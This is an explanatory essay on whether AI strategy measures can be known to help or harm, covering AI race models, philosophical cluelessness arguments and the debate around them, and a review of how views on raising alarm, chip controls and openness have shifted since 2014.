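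*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability goes beyond what that knowledge can handle. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the firms hold back out of self-interest. In between, racing and holding back are both equilibria. The firms hold back only if the danger from racing is at least as large as the extra profit growth it brings.

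A technique that makes AI systems less dangerous when they get ahead of safety knowledge can move the firms from the middle region to the one where they only race. Research that makes safety knowledge advance faster has the opposite effect on their incentives and favours restraint, though the two kinds of work look almost alike to a funder.

The middle region also provides the best argument for the structural view. Even a strategist who perfectly measured the danger, the profits and the speed of safety research could not know whether the firms there would race or hold back, because either outcome is stable once each firm expects it of the other. The same is true of Roussel's two states when they are level. An action such as a public accusation of cheating might then do great harm by shifting expectations, or have no effect.

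### Openness and delay in newer models

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the 2013 result about information. They find that transparency helps, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and so is more tempted to break an informal truce. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once, and learning that a rival is close can only lead them to lower it. In the 2026 model, firms watch one another over time, so the same knowledge lets them catch cheating. Which model fits depends on whether rivals can see a change and react to it before the race is over.

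*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models another kind of openness. Its labs publish their capability findings at once, so none can get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. This result mostly doesn't conflict with the 2013 model, because teams there reveal only how strong they are, which shows the size of a lead, whereas Gan's labs reveal how they became strong, which removes it. Gan adds that real releases would achieve much less because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

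Gan's model also raises the more basic question of whether delay reduces risk at all. A pause stops the danger that comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties, but not the danger from systems already in use, which builds up every month. With the model's numbers, an extra month of safety research cuts the danger still ahead by about 8 per cent but adds a month of exposure to existing systems. Delay is therefore worthwhile only while the danger from that month's exposure is smaller than about 8 per cent of the danger still ahead. If all the danger came from existing systems at a constant level, slowing down would increase the risk.

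In the model's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every domain, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on speed would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4 per cent. One lab that slows alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race in the model, because it provides for safety controls and audits but leaves each lab free to set its speed.

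Gan did not estimate any of these figures from data. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the 8 per cent so that the model would match another judgement in that scenario. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from later systems. Whether delay helps or harms depends on that number more than on any other in the model. This supports the structural view, because the effect of delay depends on conditions, and also the young-field view, because the data needed to determine the effect are missing.

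### Is politics chaotic?

Some people think the trouble would remain even without a race. In the LessWrong exchange about strategy research, Ngo's critic guessed that people doubt whether past work on AI safety and governance helped or harmed much more because social and political processes are inherently chaotic than because their concepts are poor. The critic thought strategy research alone wouldn't remove the doubt, and that removing it might require the ability to run many simulations of societies like ours. Ngo replied that everything seems inherently chaotic until people understand it well, as the planets' paths looked arbitrary until people understood Kepler's laws. He added that the easiest way to build a simulation of something is to have a good theory of it. The critic answered that some things really are chaotic, and the exchange ended without settling how much of the chaos in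 politics is inherent.

Ngo's example supports both of them. In the technical sense, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting point grow until they dominate. The solar system is chaotic over tens of millions of years, so no one can say where the Earth will be in its orbit a billion years from now, but over a few centuries the planets are very predictable. Whether chaos matters depends on how fast errors grow compared with how far ahead someone has to look, and nobody has worked that out for the politics of AI.

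Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains that even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster can't reliably predict the exact path of a chaotic system from slightly uncertain data, but can often predict the statistics of its motion. For example, forecasters can predict that next July in Oxford will be warmer than January, because the Earth's tilt affects the average regardless of individual storms, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day that month.

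For decisions, averages are enough. Someone who wants to know whether a pause reduces the risk needs to know only that disaster follows in, say, 28 per cent of possible futures with a pause and 30 per cent without one. They don't need to know who will be president or which laboratory will have a breakthrough. Whether a pause raises or lowers the risk can be definite even if the course of history is unpredictable.

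The averages are hard to learn. Climate scientists have well-tested physics and a long record of weather to check their models against, but there has been no earlier transition to advanced AI. Even with the critic's simulations, a researcher would have to run about 8,000 histories with the pause and 8,000 without to tell 28 per cent from 30 by the usual statistical standards, and the simulated societies would have to be accurate enough for a two-point difference to mean something. If the difference were 20 points, fewer than a hundred of each would be enough. Chaos therefore most weakens judgements about measures whose good and bad effects nearly cancel. It does less to weaken a judgement about a common speed limit that cuts the risk from 75 per cent to 4, if a gap anywhere near that size is real.

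Averages can themselves be unstable when a system can settle into more than one pattern. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, for example, the average outcome combines histories where firms race and histories where they hold back, and a small early event may decide which kind occurs.

### From a mystery to a measurement

The main objection to the structural view is that reversals are predictable when they follow a known rule. For example, a race leader considering a four-month slowdown would need only to measure its lead to know whether slowing down would help or hurt.

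In the example, when the lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months, the leader's best choice is not to slow down at all, and the risk stays at 20 per cent. If the leader could measure its lead first, it could use almost all of it for preparation and still arrive ahead, which would reduce the average risk to about 14 per cent.

Much of the structural view survives, because the advice would still change with the lead, but the view no longer justifies despair. Any stronger conclusion depends on whether people can measure the quantities that determine if an action helps or harms. Some of these look much easier to measure than others.

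The lead is the easiest to estimate, because observers can test the systems that companies release and roughly gauge how much computing power each company owns. But how long a lead lasts depends on its source. A company that is ahead because it owns more chips will probably still be ahead after a slowdown, while one that is ahead because of a single clever method may lose its lead as soon as a rival discovers it. Today's lead may also differ from the lead at the end of the race, which is the one that matters. The chance of disaster is harder to estimate because it concerns systems nobody has built. Enmity and how bad leaders think losing control would be depend on what those leaders want and believe, and have no agreed scale.

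Rivals also have reasons to make the size of the lead hard to measure. In the slowdown example, the company behind gains if the leader believes it has plenty of time. If the company is three months behind, it will want to look twelve months behind, and it can do so by keeping its best system private. Knowing this, the leader should distrust signs of a long lead, even accurate ones. A rival that really is a year behind then has no easy way to prove it, and the leader gives up a slowdown that would have been safe.

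A state's motive to hide its work depends on how close the race is. When the two states in Roussel's model are level, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so each gains by proving that it has stopped and has reason to welcome inspectors. When the frontrunner's chance of winning is 73 per cent, the laggard would rather continue in secret while the frontrunner pauses. Inspection is therefore easiest to arrange when the race is close and both sides fear the result, and it may have to be arranged before one side pulls ahead.

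A strategist can also look for measures whose effect has the same sign whatever the missing quantities turn out to be. In the 2013 model, less enmity always means less risk, whatever the teams know and however many there are. Roussel and colleagues found that a smaller prize for the winner always leaves more room for a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, faster progress in safety knowledge never favours racing over restraint. The reversals mostly come from actions that change one player's speed, the number of players or what they know about one another, while actions that weaken the motive to race have effects in the same direction throughout each of these models.

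That result is useful for choosing what to work on, but it doesn't show how to reduce enmity, and the available actions have side effects. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust by sharing technologies and discoveries, which might also show them how close their rivals are. In their model, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent when two teams at maximum enmity race, skill matters (μ = 2), and each team knows only its own capability. If openness makes all capabilities public and halves the enmity, the chance falls to 23 per cent. If it makes them public but leaves the enmity unchanged, the chance rises to 42 per cent. Openness lowers the risk only if it reduces enmity by more than about a quarter, and nobody knows how to measure enmity that precisely.

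## The case that no attainable theory could settle the sign

If the race ended and left one careful developer with no rivals, nobody would have to estimate a lead or guess how a competitor would react. Some philosophers think that people trying to do good with AI still couldn't tell whether a given step helps or harms, because of what they are aiming for. Someone who wants the whole future to go better, for everyone who will ever live, has to care about all the consequences of a step, and most of those are too distant to foresee.

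Philosophers call this condition cluelessness. A clueless person has no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. Someone facing ordinary uncertainty can still judge whether a bet is good, which a clueless person can't do. For example, a gambler who wins three pounds if a fair coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails doesn't know how the coin will land, but does know that the bet is good.

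### Simple and complex cluelessness

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separated simple sources of cluelessness from complex ones and argued that the simple ones are harmless. A swimmer who rescues a drowning child might be saving a future dictator or the person who stops one. The swimmer has no more reason to expect one than the other, so the two possibilities cancel and the swimmer can decide based on the value of the child's life.

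In complex cases there are specific reasons on each side, and they aren't symmetrical. Mosquito nets save children from malaria, but they also change the size of later populations, which affects economic growth, the climate and the number of animals on farms. An analyst could find evidence about any of these effects, but there is no agreed way to add them up. Most questions in AI strategy look complex in this sense. A pause gives safety researchers more time but may give the lead to a careless developer, and nothing suggests that these two effects are the same size.

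### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, who did conceptual research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has built the most detailed argument that people are clueless about everything they do for the far future. He made it in a sequence of posts and a summary that shares Greaves's title. The argument starts from unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or having thought of them only in crude groups. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers a lifeless universe, one full of contented machines and one full of suffering. Anyone who gives that group a single value is averaging over futures they have never pictured.

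DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises. The normative premise concerns what justifies preferring action A to action B on impartial altruistic grounds, which count everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live. A person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could list and add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. DiGiovanni thinks the preference is arbitrary without such a reason, even if A follows a sensible rule of thumb.

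According to the conceptual premise, people who understand the consequences too crudely have no such grounds. They should neither put a precise expected value on each action nor force themselves to make a best guess about which is better. DiGiovanni objects that naming a number is arbitrary, since people have no reason to pick one over many others, and not merely uncomfortable, as critics often reply.

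The empirical premise is that people's grasp of the consequences is that crude for any two actions. DiGiovanni points out how little anyone knows about the development of superintelligence or a civilisation spread through space, and that new considerations have reversed earlier verdicts. He also thinks people find hypotheses in a biased way, for instance by noticing the ones that interest them, so the possibilities they know about don't represent the rest well.

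If all three premises are true, nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion still apply, because they don't depend on the total value of an action's consequences.

Ngo objected that people face the same difficulties in much simpler decisions, where they can't model everything and are unaware of some things, yet presumably aren't clueless. DiGiovanni answers that judgment becomes trustworthy past a threshold, when people understand the mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar cases. A doctor choosing between two antibiotics meets both conditions, but DiGiovanni thinks someone choosing between two policies for the sake of the next million years meets neither.

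### A measure with no sign

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure either gains or loses 100 units of value, and the evidence permits any chance of gain *p* between 0.45 and 0.60. The expected value is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. It ranges from −10 to +20, so the measure has no definite sign, which illustrates the conceptual premise.

Someone who insists on one number could take the middle of the range, 0.525, and get an expected value of +5. The leader in the four-month slowdown did much the same by treating every lead from zero to twelve months as equally likely and averaging. DiGiovanni would ask what justifies the equal weights. If nothing does, the average is no better than one that leans towards either end. His rule is therefore that a person may prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. By this rule,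 neither the measure nor doing nothing, which is worth 0, is preferable to the other.

Research can give the measure a sign, though, as with estimates of a leader's lead, a narrower range doesn't always do it.

| Chance of gain after research | Expected value | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.60 (no change) | −10 to +20 | None |
| 0.48 to 0.56 | −4 to +12 | None |
| 0.51 to 0.60 | +2 to +20 | Positive |
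| 0.45 to 0.49 | −10 to −2 | Negative |

The sign changes at one half here, so a researcher has to find evidence about which side of one half the chance falls on. Ruling out chances below 0.51 would settle the sign, whereas narrowing the range to 0.48–0.56 would not, even though that nearly halves it.

Unawareness makes this harder in two ways. First, grouping outcomes crudely makes the stakes imprecise as well as the chances. If the gain could be worth anywhere from 80 to 120, the chance of gain has to exceed 0.556 before the measure is certain to have a positive expected value, so a range of 0.51 to 0.60 no longer settles the sign. Second, outcomes nobody has thought of widen the range of expected values. If the gain stays at 100 and its chance at 0.51 to 0.60, but one time in ten an unimagined outcome worth between −50 and +50 decides the matter, the expected value runs from about −3 to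 +23 and could have either sign.

Two actions can be comparable even if their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose a second measure is identical to the first, except that it certainly does one more unit of good. Its expected value ranges from −9 to +21, and it is better than the first at every probability, so it is the better choice even under the strict rule. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers all pairs of actions only because he thinks no such bonus is certain in real life, since the extra unit of good would have unforeseeable effects of its own. His formal argument doesn't establish that claim about the world.

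### What a better theory would have to do

None of this shows that the doubt is permanent. *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026) is the published record of questions DiGiovanni took online in July 2026. Ngo had already asked him whether a theory of society and politics about as good as twentieth-century economics would end cluelessness about projects such as founding AI safety movements. DiGiovanni had said no, because a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike the cases such a theory would cover.

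Ben West, another participant, supposed a theory just as good about the right subject, movements that try to shape transformative technologies. He asked which of these explained the remaining pessimism:

- Researchers haven't yet developed the theory.
- Nobody could ever validate it, because nobody observes how valuable the far future turns out to be, and skill at near-term forecasts doesn't carry over.
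- Even a validated theory would miss what matters most, because the decisive considerations may be of a kind that no theory can reach.

DiGiovanni replied that it was mostly the undeveloped theory, though he was open to the other explanations. He thinks people could realistically get enough information to end cluelessness, given enough modelling, without having to observe the far future. Astronomers, for example, can calculate what will happen to the Sun in five billion years.

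He sets a very high standard, however. If researchers test the theory on near-term forecasts, he sees no reason why accuracy over a few years should extend to the long term with the precision required, even if AI makes those forecasts much better. If they argue instead that the theory captures enough of the relevant factors, it has to account for a web of causes he calls "ludicrously complex" and still be simple enough to use. Something like the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, wouldn't qualify, since nobody can calculate a society's future from it. He suspects that people would remain clueless even with West's theory, but he found it hard to be sure without a concrete picture of it. Sufficiently advanced AI might meet the standard, unless some of the information is unobtainable in principle, such as facts about universes that have no causal connection with ours.

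This is much weaker than saying the sign is unknowable. DiGiovanni even guesses that people are getting slightly less clueless, mainly because living through fast AI progress helps them reason about what will govern the far future. He and Ngo therefore agree that the missing theory is the problem, but disagree about how much theory would be enough. A young-field optimist can accept most of DiGiovanni's account and dispute only his guess about the size of the gap, which neither of them has a way to measure.

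### The medieval longtermist

In a passage West quoted in the same exchange, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagined people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. Such people would probably have overlooked science, and might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force. The worry is that people today are in the same position. Greaves and MacAskill don't think this rules out planning for the far future, because they regard unawareness as one more way of lacking information, and people who lack information can still weigh the possibilities they know of.

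West finds the comparison less compelling than it looks, because researchers who study how long historical influences persist generally find weaker effects than people imagine. Another participant proposed gunpowder, which alchemists discovered by accident while looking for eternal life. No amount of careful thought would have let them estimate the harm from modern warfare. But the participant added that somebody would probably have discovered gunpowder anyway, so the alchemists are responsible only for making it arrive some years sooner.

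The medieval example also depends on readers assuming that science and industry turned out well and religious violence didn't. But science and industry led to nuclear weapons and AI too. Someone who is clueless about total consequences can't say that the scientific revolution was good on balance, so they can't say that the medieval planners were wrong to overlook it. The example shows that people's verdicts change a great deal over eight centuries, but calling that change a corrected mistake assumes that people can sometimes get the sign right.

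It is debatable whether more recent cases count as unawareness. West, who thinks that discoveries of this sort have slowed, asked for the clearest example of a confident verdict that had reversed. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. Many people who cared about animals thought these clearly good until they considered that diners may switch to smaller animals such as chickens, many more of which suffer for the same amount of meat. West replied that he had heard this argument at one of his first conferences and that it went back at least to 2007, so people had misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni would reply that knowing of a risk in outline, without the specific causal path, is a kind of unawareness. If West is right, ordinary estimation would have prevented the error, as the young-field view predicts. On DiGiovanni's broader definition, almost any serious misjudgment counts as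 unawareness, so historical examples are easier to find but weaker evidence for his view.

### Jesse Clifton's resignation

Jesse Clifton gave up leading the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks), because of this argument. He had thought for six years that this was the most important work in the world. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explained that over the past year or so he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of work meant to reduce such risks. He thought it plausible that the same holds for attempts to improve total welfare generally.

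Clifton moved part-time to the funder Polaris Ventures to lead its grants on animal welfare. He thought his overall moral views were more likely to support that work, but was unsure whether cluelessness undermined it too. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said they took the arguments seriously and accepted that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, but they kept the mission.

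The other conceptual researchers at the centre, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not, though they shared the same cause and were responding to much the same considerations. The arguments can therefore persuade careful people even when the conclusion goes against their interests. But the researchers who were persuaded worked closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached the view independently.

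### Do unknown effects cancel out?

DiGiovanni's summary opened a contest for objections. Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, reported that the contest drew 76 essays and awarded a first prize of $2,500 and two joint second prizes of $1,500. The judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who has written on the subject. They withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 and said that nobody had significantly changed their minds. Two of the three had already adopted the position under attack, so the withheld prize is weak evidence about whether the objections are sound.

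A common objection, which predates the contest, is that people who have no idea which way the unknown effects point should perhaps expect the good and bad ones to balance, and decide based on what they can see. MacAskill makes this argument about how small acts change who gets born. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which way effects point is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering one new consequence should also change what a person expects of those still undiscovered, so the expected effects no longer balance.

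In the July exchange a questioner tested this with an example that Mogensen quotes in his paper *Maximal Cluelessness*. An urn holds coins with one black and one grey side, and for every coin with a given bias there is another with the opposite bias. Someone who draws a coin knows nothing about its bias, but should still put the chance that it lands grey at exactly one half. If unknown effects were like this urn, they would cancel. DiGiovanni thinks they are more like an urn that somebody filled with coins that caught their eye, because his arguments about biased discovery are reasons to doubt the symmetry.

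He seems right that exact cancellation is a strong assumption and that nobody has justified it. But his conclusion also requires the unknown part to be large enough to outweigh the known part for every pair of actions. In the earlier example, unimagined outcomes shifted the expected value by up to 5 either way, which was enough to remove the sign from a measure worth between +2 and +20. A measure worth between +10 and +20 would have kept its sign, with a range of +4 to +23. The questioner asked whether worries about biased discovery justify a spread of limited or unlimited width. Much of the dispute depends on that width. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another entry, suggests looking for it directly, by starting from an idealised case of a button and a certain catastrophe and adding complications one at a time to find where a justified preference becomes arbitrary.

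### Does near-term value last?

An action's distant effects matter less if they fade. A commenter on Clifton's statement thought that the effects over the first hundred years or so approximate the total well enough, and West's point about historical influences supports this. The argument may let us judge whether much ordinary charity does good, but it offers little help to AI strategists, because the outcomes they care about most, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, don't fade. Anyone who says that effects die out within a century also gives up the usual reason for thinking AI strategy so important.

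One entrant argued almost the opposite, that some good effects tend to renew themselves. People who learn to read can go on to learn other things, notice their errors and use their skills in new situations. Later generations also have selfish reasons to avoid the worst results of what they inherit, and no comparable reason to remove the good ones. The entrant thought these features together give some reason to expect that an action that looks better now will remain better. A critic answered that education may help people who are speeding up AI as much as those trying to make it safe. The entrant replied that the content of the education matters, and that teaching people to recognise their own biases isn't neutral between the two groups.

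Self-interest gives people a reason to repair a damaged harbour or a bad school system, but it protects them much less in a race, where each developer may do what is best for itself and leave everyone in danger. The bias towards repair that the reply relies on is therefore weakest in the cases that the race models describe.

### Does trying beat not trying?

If two equally skilled teams get the rules of a new board game and only one spends an hour studying them, most people would bet on that team, although it has had no feedback on its plans. By the same reasoning, people who think hard about AI should do at least a little better than people who don't, and that is enough to give their actions a positive sign.

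DiGiovanni quotes a related argument from a critic, Lewis. Forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, so Lewis expects similar thinking to produce better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are good. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak positive evidence. But he also points to the bias in which hypotheses people think of and the difficulty of modelling such complex consequences, and he finds no principled way to weigh these problems against the evidence.

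The board game overstates the planners' skill because its rules define winning. Geopolitical forecasters can also learn their scores when events settle the questions. Being right more often than wrong is not enough either. Someone who picks the better action 55 per cent of the time, gaining 80 units when right and losing 100 when wrong, loses one unit on average. In the worked example, "better than chance" means that the whole range lies above one half, which is the point in dispute. Lewis needs evidence that forecasting skill extends to consequences nobody has scored. DiGiovanni can't show that it doesn't, and his doubts are no better tested than Lewis's claim.

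In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, the competition's discussion thread, one participant gave a different argument that some preferences survive cluelessness. The participant saw a tension between total cluelessness and instrumental convergence, the idea that resources are useful for almost any goal. If that idea holds, an altruist apparently has reason to prefer more resources to fewer. But the altruist also has to predict who will later control the resources and what they will want, and DiGiovanni thinks people can't foresee that well enough.

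### Preferences without a sign

The judges were more impressed by entrants who accepted sets of probabilities and asked whether they really leave people without guidance. Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* to the abruptness of the strict rule. The measure in the worked example is justified when the lowest permitted chance of gain is 0.501, but has no justification when it is 0.499. He prefers to treat support for a preference as a matter of degree. One formula he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The original measure has a range of −10 to +20, so its midpoint is 5 and its half-width is 15. Doing nothing has a midpoint and half-width of zero, so the support for the measure is one third. A value above 1 would mean that the ranges don't overlap.

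One judge found the idea of graded preference novel but doubted it could guide anyone, because the edges of the range are vague. The formula is sensitive to those edges, and support falls from one third to zero if the lowest reasonable chance of gain is 0.40 instead of 0.45. Vinding thinks the vagueness supports his view, since a range without sharp edges is a poor basis for an all-or-nothing verdict.

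*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, another winner, gives an example in which a person has no idea whether some claim X is true, so the permitted probabilities run from below 0.01 to above 0.99. One option saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither gamble beats the third option at every permitted probability, so under the strict rule the person has no reason to prefer either gamble to it. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives on average, whatever the probability of X. The coin toss therefore beats saving one life for certain at every permitted probability, and the person is justified in preferring it.

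The essay generalises this. If an action is never the best one available under any permitted probability, some mixture of other actions beats it under all of them. The author concluded that people should avoid such actions and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one permitted probability. The actions to avoid are harder to identify than the essay first suggested. It tested, for example, whether a gift of $5 could ever look better than both $4.99 and $5.01, but the author conceded to a commenter that $5 might tie with those amounts without being worse.

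Clifton raised another difficulty. Someone who prefers the coin toss to the certain life knows that, once the coin has landed, they will no longer prefer the gamble it selected. He thought this was an unfortunate feature of the strict rule and wanted to repair it, but he didn't know how.

Even if the essay is right, its rule seldom settles the sign. In the worked example, taking the measure is best if the chance of gain is above one half and doing nothing is best if it is below, so the rule permits both. One of the judges gave an example from AI strategy, in which continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one reasonable set of beliefs and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. The rule would allow the employee either to stay or to leave.

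## How often AI strategy has reversed since 2014, and why

Ben West doubts that reversals are still common. When he joined effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, its members often talked about crucial considerations and about "Cause X", a problem more important than any they had yet noticed. In an exchange that Tremlett and DiGiovanni recorded, he said that they have mostly stopped. They did find some new considerations, but the discussions at the movement's conferences sound to him like "more precise versions of what was discussed in 2016".

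If West is right, people have spent the past decade gathering evidence about possibilities they had already listed and have added few new ones. That would weaken DiGiovanni's argument, which relies on outcomes that nobody has thought of. West admitted that the movement may be bad at finding new considerations, or that a big surprise may still come.

### Known in outline

Their main example was the early effort to warn people about AI. DiGiovanni thought the people doing this work had seen it as clearly good until they realized that warnings can also attract people who want to build the technology. West replied that people already knew about this risk but misjudged its size. Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" for it in 2011, and at a conference in 2015 somebody told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was doing net harm for this reason.

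As with beef, DiGiovanni answered that they knew of the risk only in general terms. People can know that publicity might backfire without picturing specific ways it could, such as a wealthy reader taking the warning to heart and starting an AI company. He thinks they gave the risk too little weight for that reason.

The two also disagreed about what counts as a reversal. West wanted cases where people moved from a narrow estimate on one side of zero to a narrow estimate on the other. DiGiovanni thought this was too strict, since people who work on the far future rarely have narrow estimates. In his view, a move from a range of −40 to +60 to a range of −60 to +40 would be some evidence that the first verdict was fragile.

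DiGiovanni's looser test counts reversals that prove little. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that a measure helps should expect to learn that it does harm four times in ten. Reversals at that rate would only show that the person had stated their doubts accurately. Reversals suggest unawareness if they happen more often than people's stated confidence allows, and checking this requires verdicts written down in advance.

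### Bostrom's list of 2014

The closest thing to such a record is the list of signposts in Bostrom's 2014 talk. A good signpost is concrete enough that people can tell whether an action produces more of it, and basic enough that they can be fairly sure whether more is better. Bostrom called his signposts "very tentative" and attached no probabilities to them. Nobody has surveyed the field about the list since, so the best guide to opinion is what people in the field have argued and done.

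Bostrom's best guess was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better. Faster chips would bring advanced AI sooner, and they might let people build it by brute force without understanding it. This view has mostly held, but strategists now apply it mainly to rivals. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backs limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some critics of these limits say that shortages have pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. Bostrom had seen developers' need for more insight as an advantage of scarce hardware.

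**A long lead for the first project.** Bostrom wanted the first successful team to be many years ahead, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. The actual gaps are much smaller. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Opinion has split on whether a long lead would be good, because a group years ahead of everyone else could use its AI to seize power. People who mainly fear an AI takeover still tend to want a long lead, while those who mainly fear a human takeover are much less sure.

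Bostrom wanted faster progress on the control problem, which is how to keep advanced AI under human control, and hardly anyone in the field disagrees. The disputes are about particular techniques. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, wrote in 2023 that he still stood behind his reasons for working on it, but others think it did more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

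Bostrom called the growth of effective altruism "robustly good", his most confident language about anything on the list, and that judgment has held up worst. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud. The movement also helped fund the AI race when Open Philanthropy, its biggest funder, gave OpenAI 30 million dollars in 2017. The movement's defenders can point to the safety research it paid for and the lives its charities have saved. Informed people now disagree about whether its growth was good for AI.

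**Economic growth.** Bostrom found it very hard to tell whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk, and it still is. Growth may bring dangerous technology sooner, but richer societies also spend more on safety. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner published an economic model in which faster growth could reduce total risk because of that extra spending. The answer depends on how the danger grows with the economy, which nobody has measured.

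In 2014, Bostrom gave four of the five signposts a definite sign, positive or negative. If he had been 70 per cent confident in each, he should have expected about one of the four to turn out wrong. Two have become disputed and none has clearly reversed, so the list is not evidence that verdicts are less stable than a careful person would have expected. The list also leaves out the actions that people argue about most.

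### Raising public alarm

When Bostrom gave his talk, most people who worried about advanced AI wanted many more people to worry. His book *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and the following January thousands of people signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. West guesses that most of those involved thought their work could easily do harm as well as good. DiGiovanni thinks they believed it was good on balance, and would still have believed so however they reasonably accounted for what they didn't know. Both are remembering or guessing, because hardly anyone recorded their confidence at the time.

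The argument that alarm about AI backfired is based on the fact that some of the alarmed people went on to build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 several of its staff, including Amodei, left to start Anthropic, again partly out of concern for safety. Altman said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and perhaps the best-known critic warning about AI, had done more to speed up advanced AI than anyone else.

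This evidence is real, but it doesn't show whether the warnings brought today's systems forward by several years or by a few months. Google already owned DeepMind, a company founded to build general AI, when Bostrom spoke, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design that today's language models use. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he joined the field in 2014 because of the progress he had seen and the medical benefits he hoped for. Altman also had an interest in describing his critics as the cause of his company.

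The first reversal on raising alarm about AI came mainly from rivals' responses, as frightened people entered the race. Opinion of raising alarm became more favourable after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because conditions had changed. An attention hazard is worst when few people know what a technology could do. Once every large company and government is investing in AI, another warning gives would-be builders little new information, but it may still persuade voters and lawmakers. The same warning could therefore have done harm in 2014 and good in 2023, even if everyone had judged it correctly both times.

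In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and some people in the field blame their own advocacy for turning his administration against them. The politics had shifted by late 2026. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans had taken little action on AI, following President Trump's lead, but that Democrats would control both houses of Congress from January and some had called for legislation. Common Dreams (2026) reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

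It is not yet clear whether alarm about AI will lead to a good law, a bad one or partisan deadlock. Alarm also has a newer side effect, because companies that warn that their products are dangerously powerful are also telling investors that the products are powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial races make the risks worse, but he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a 30-trillion-dollar market. He doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

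### Releasing research and model weights

OpenAI argued for openness when it started. Musk and Altman said in 2015 that the best protection against someone misusing powerful AI was for many people to have it, and OpenAI encouraged its researchers to publish. Critics replied within weeks that giving many people access would be a disaster if advanced AI turned out to be easier to use for attack than for defence.

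OpenAI's founders didn't expect it to stay open. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to the others that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The public learned of this only in 2024, when OpenAI published the emails during a lawsuit. In 2019 the company held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. It never released the weights of the next model, GPT-3. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. In 2023 Sutskever told a journalist that the company had been wrong to share so much.

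OpenAI's move away from openness looked like a reversal to outsiders, but Sutskever had argued seven years earlier that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. If he was right, the policy changed because the effect of openness changed, from helpful while models were weak to harmful once they were strong. The change also suited OpenAI commercially, because by then it earned money by selling access to models that nobody else could copy.

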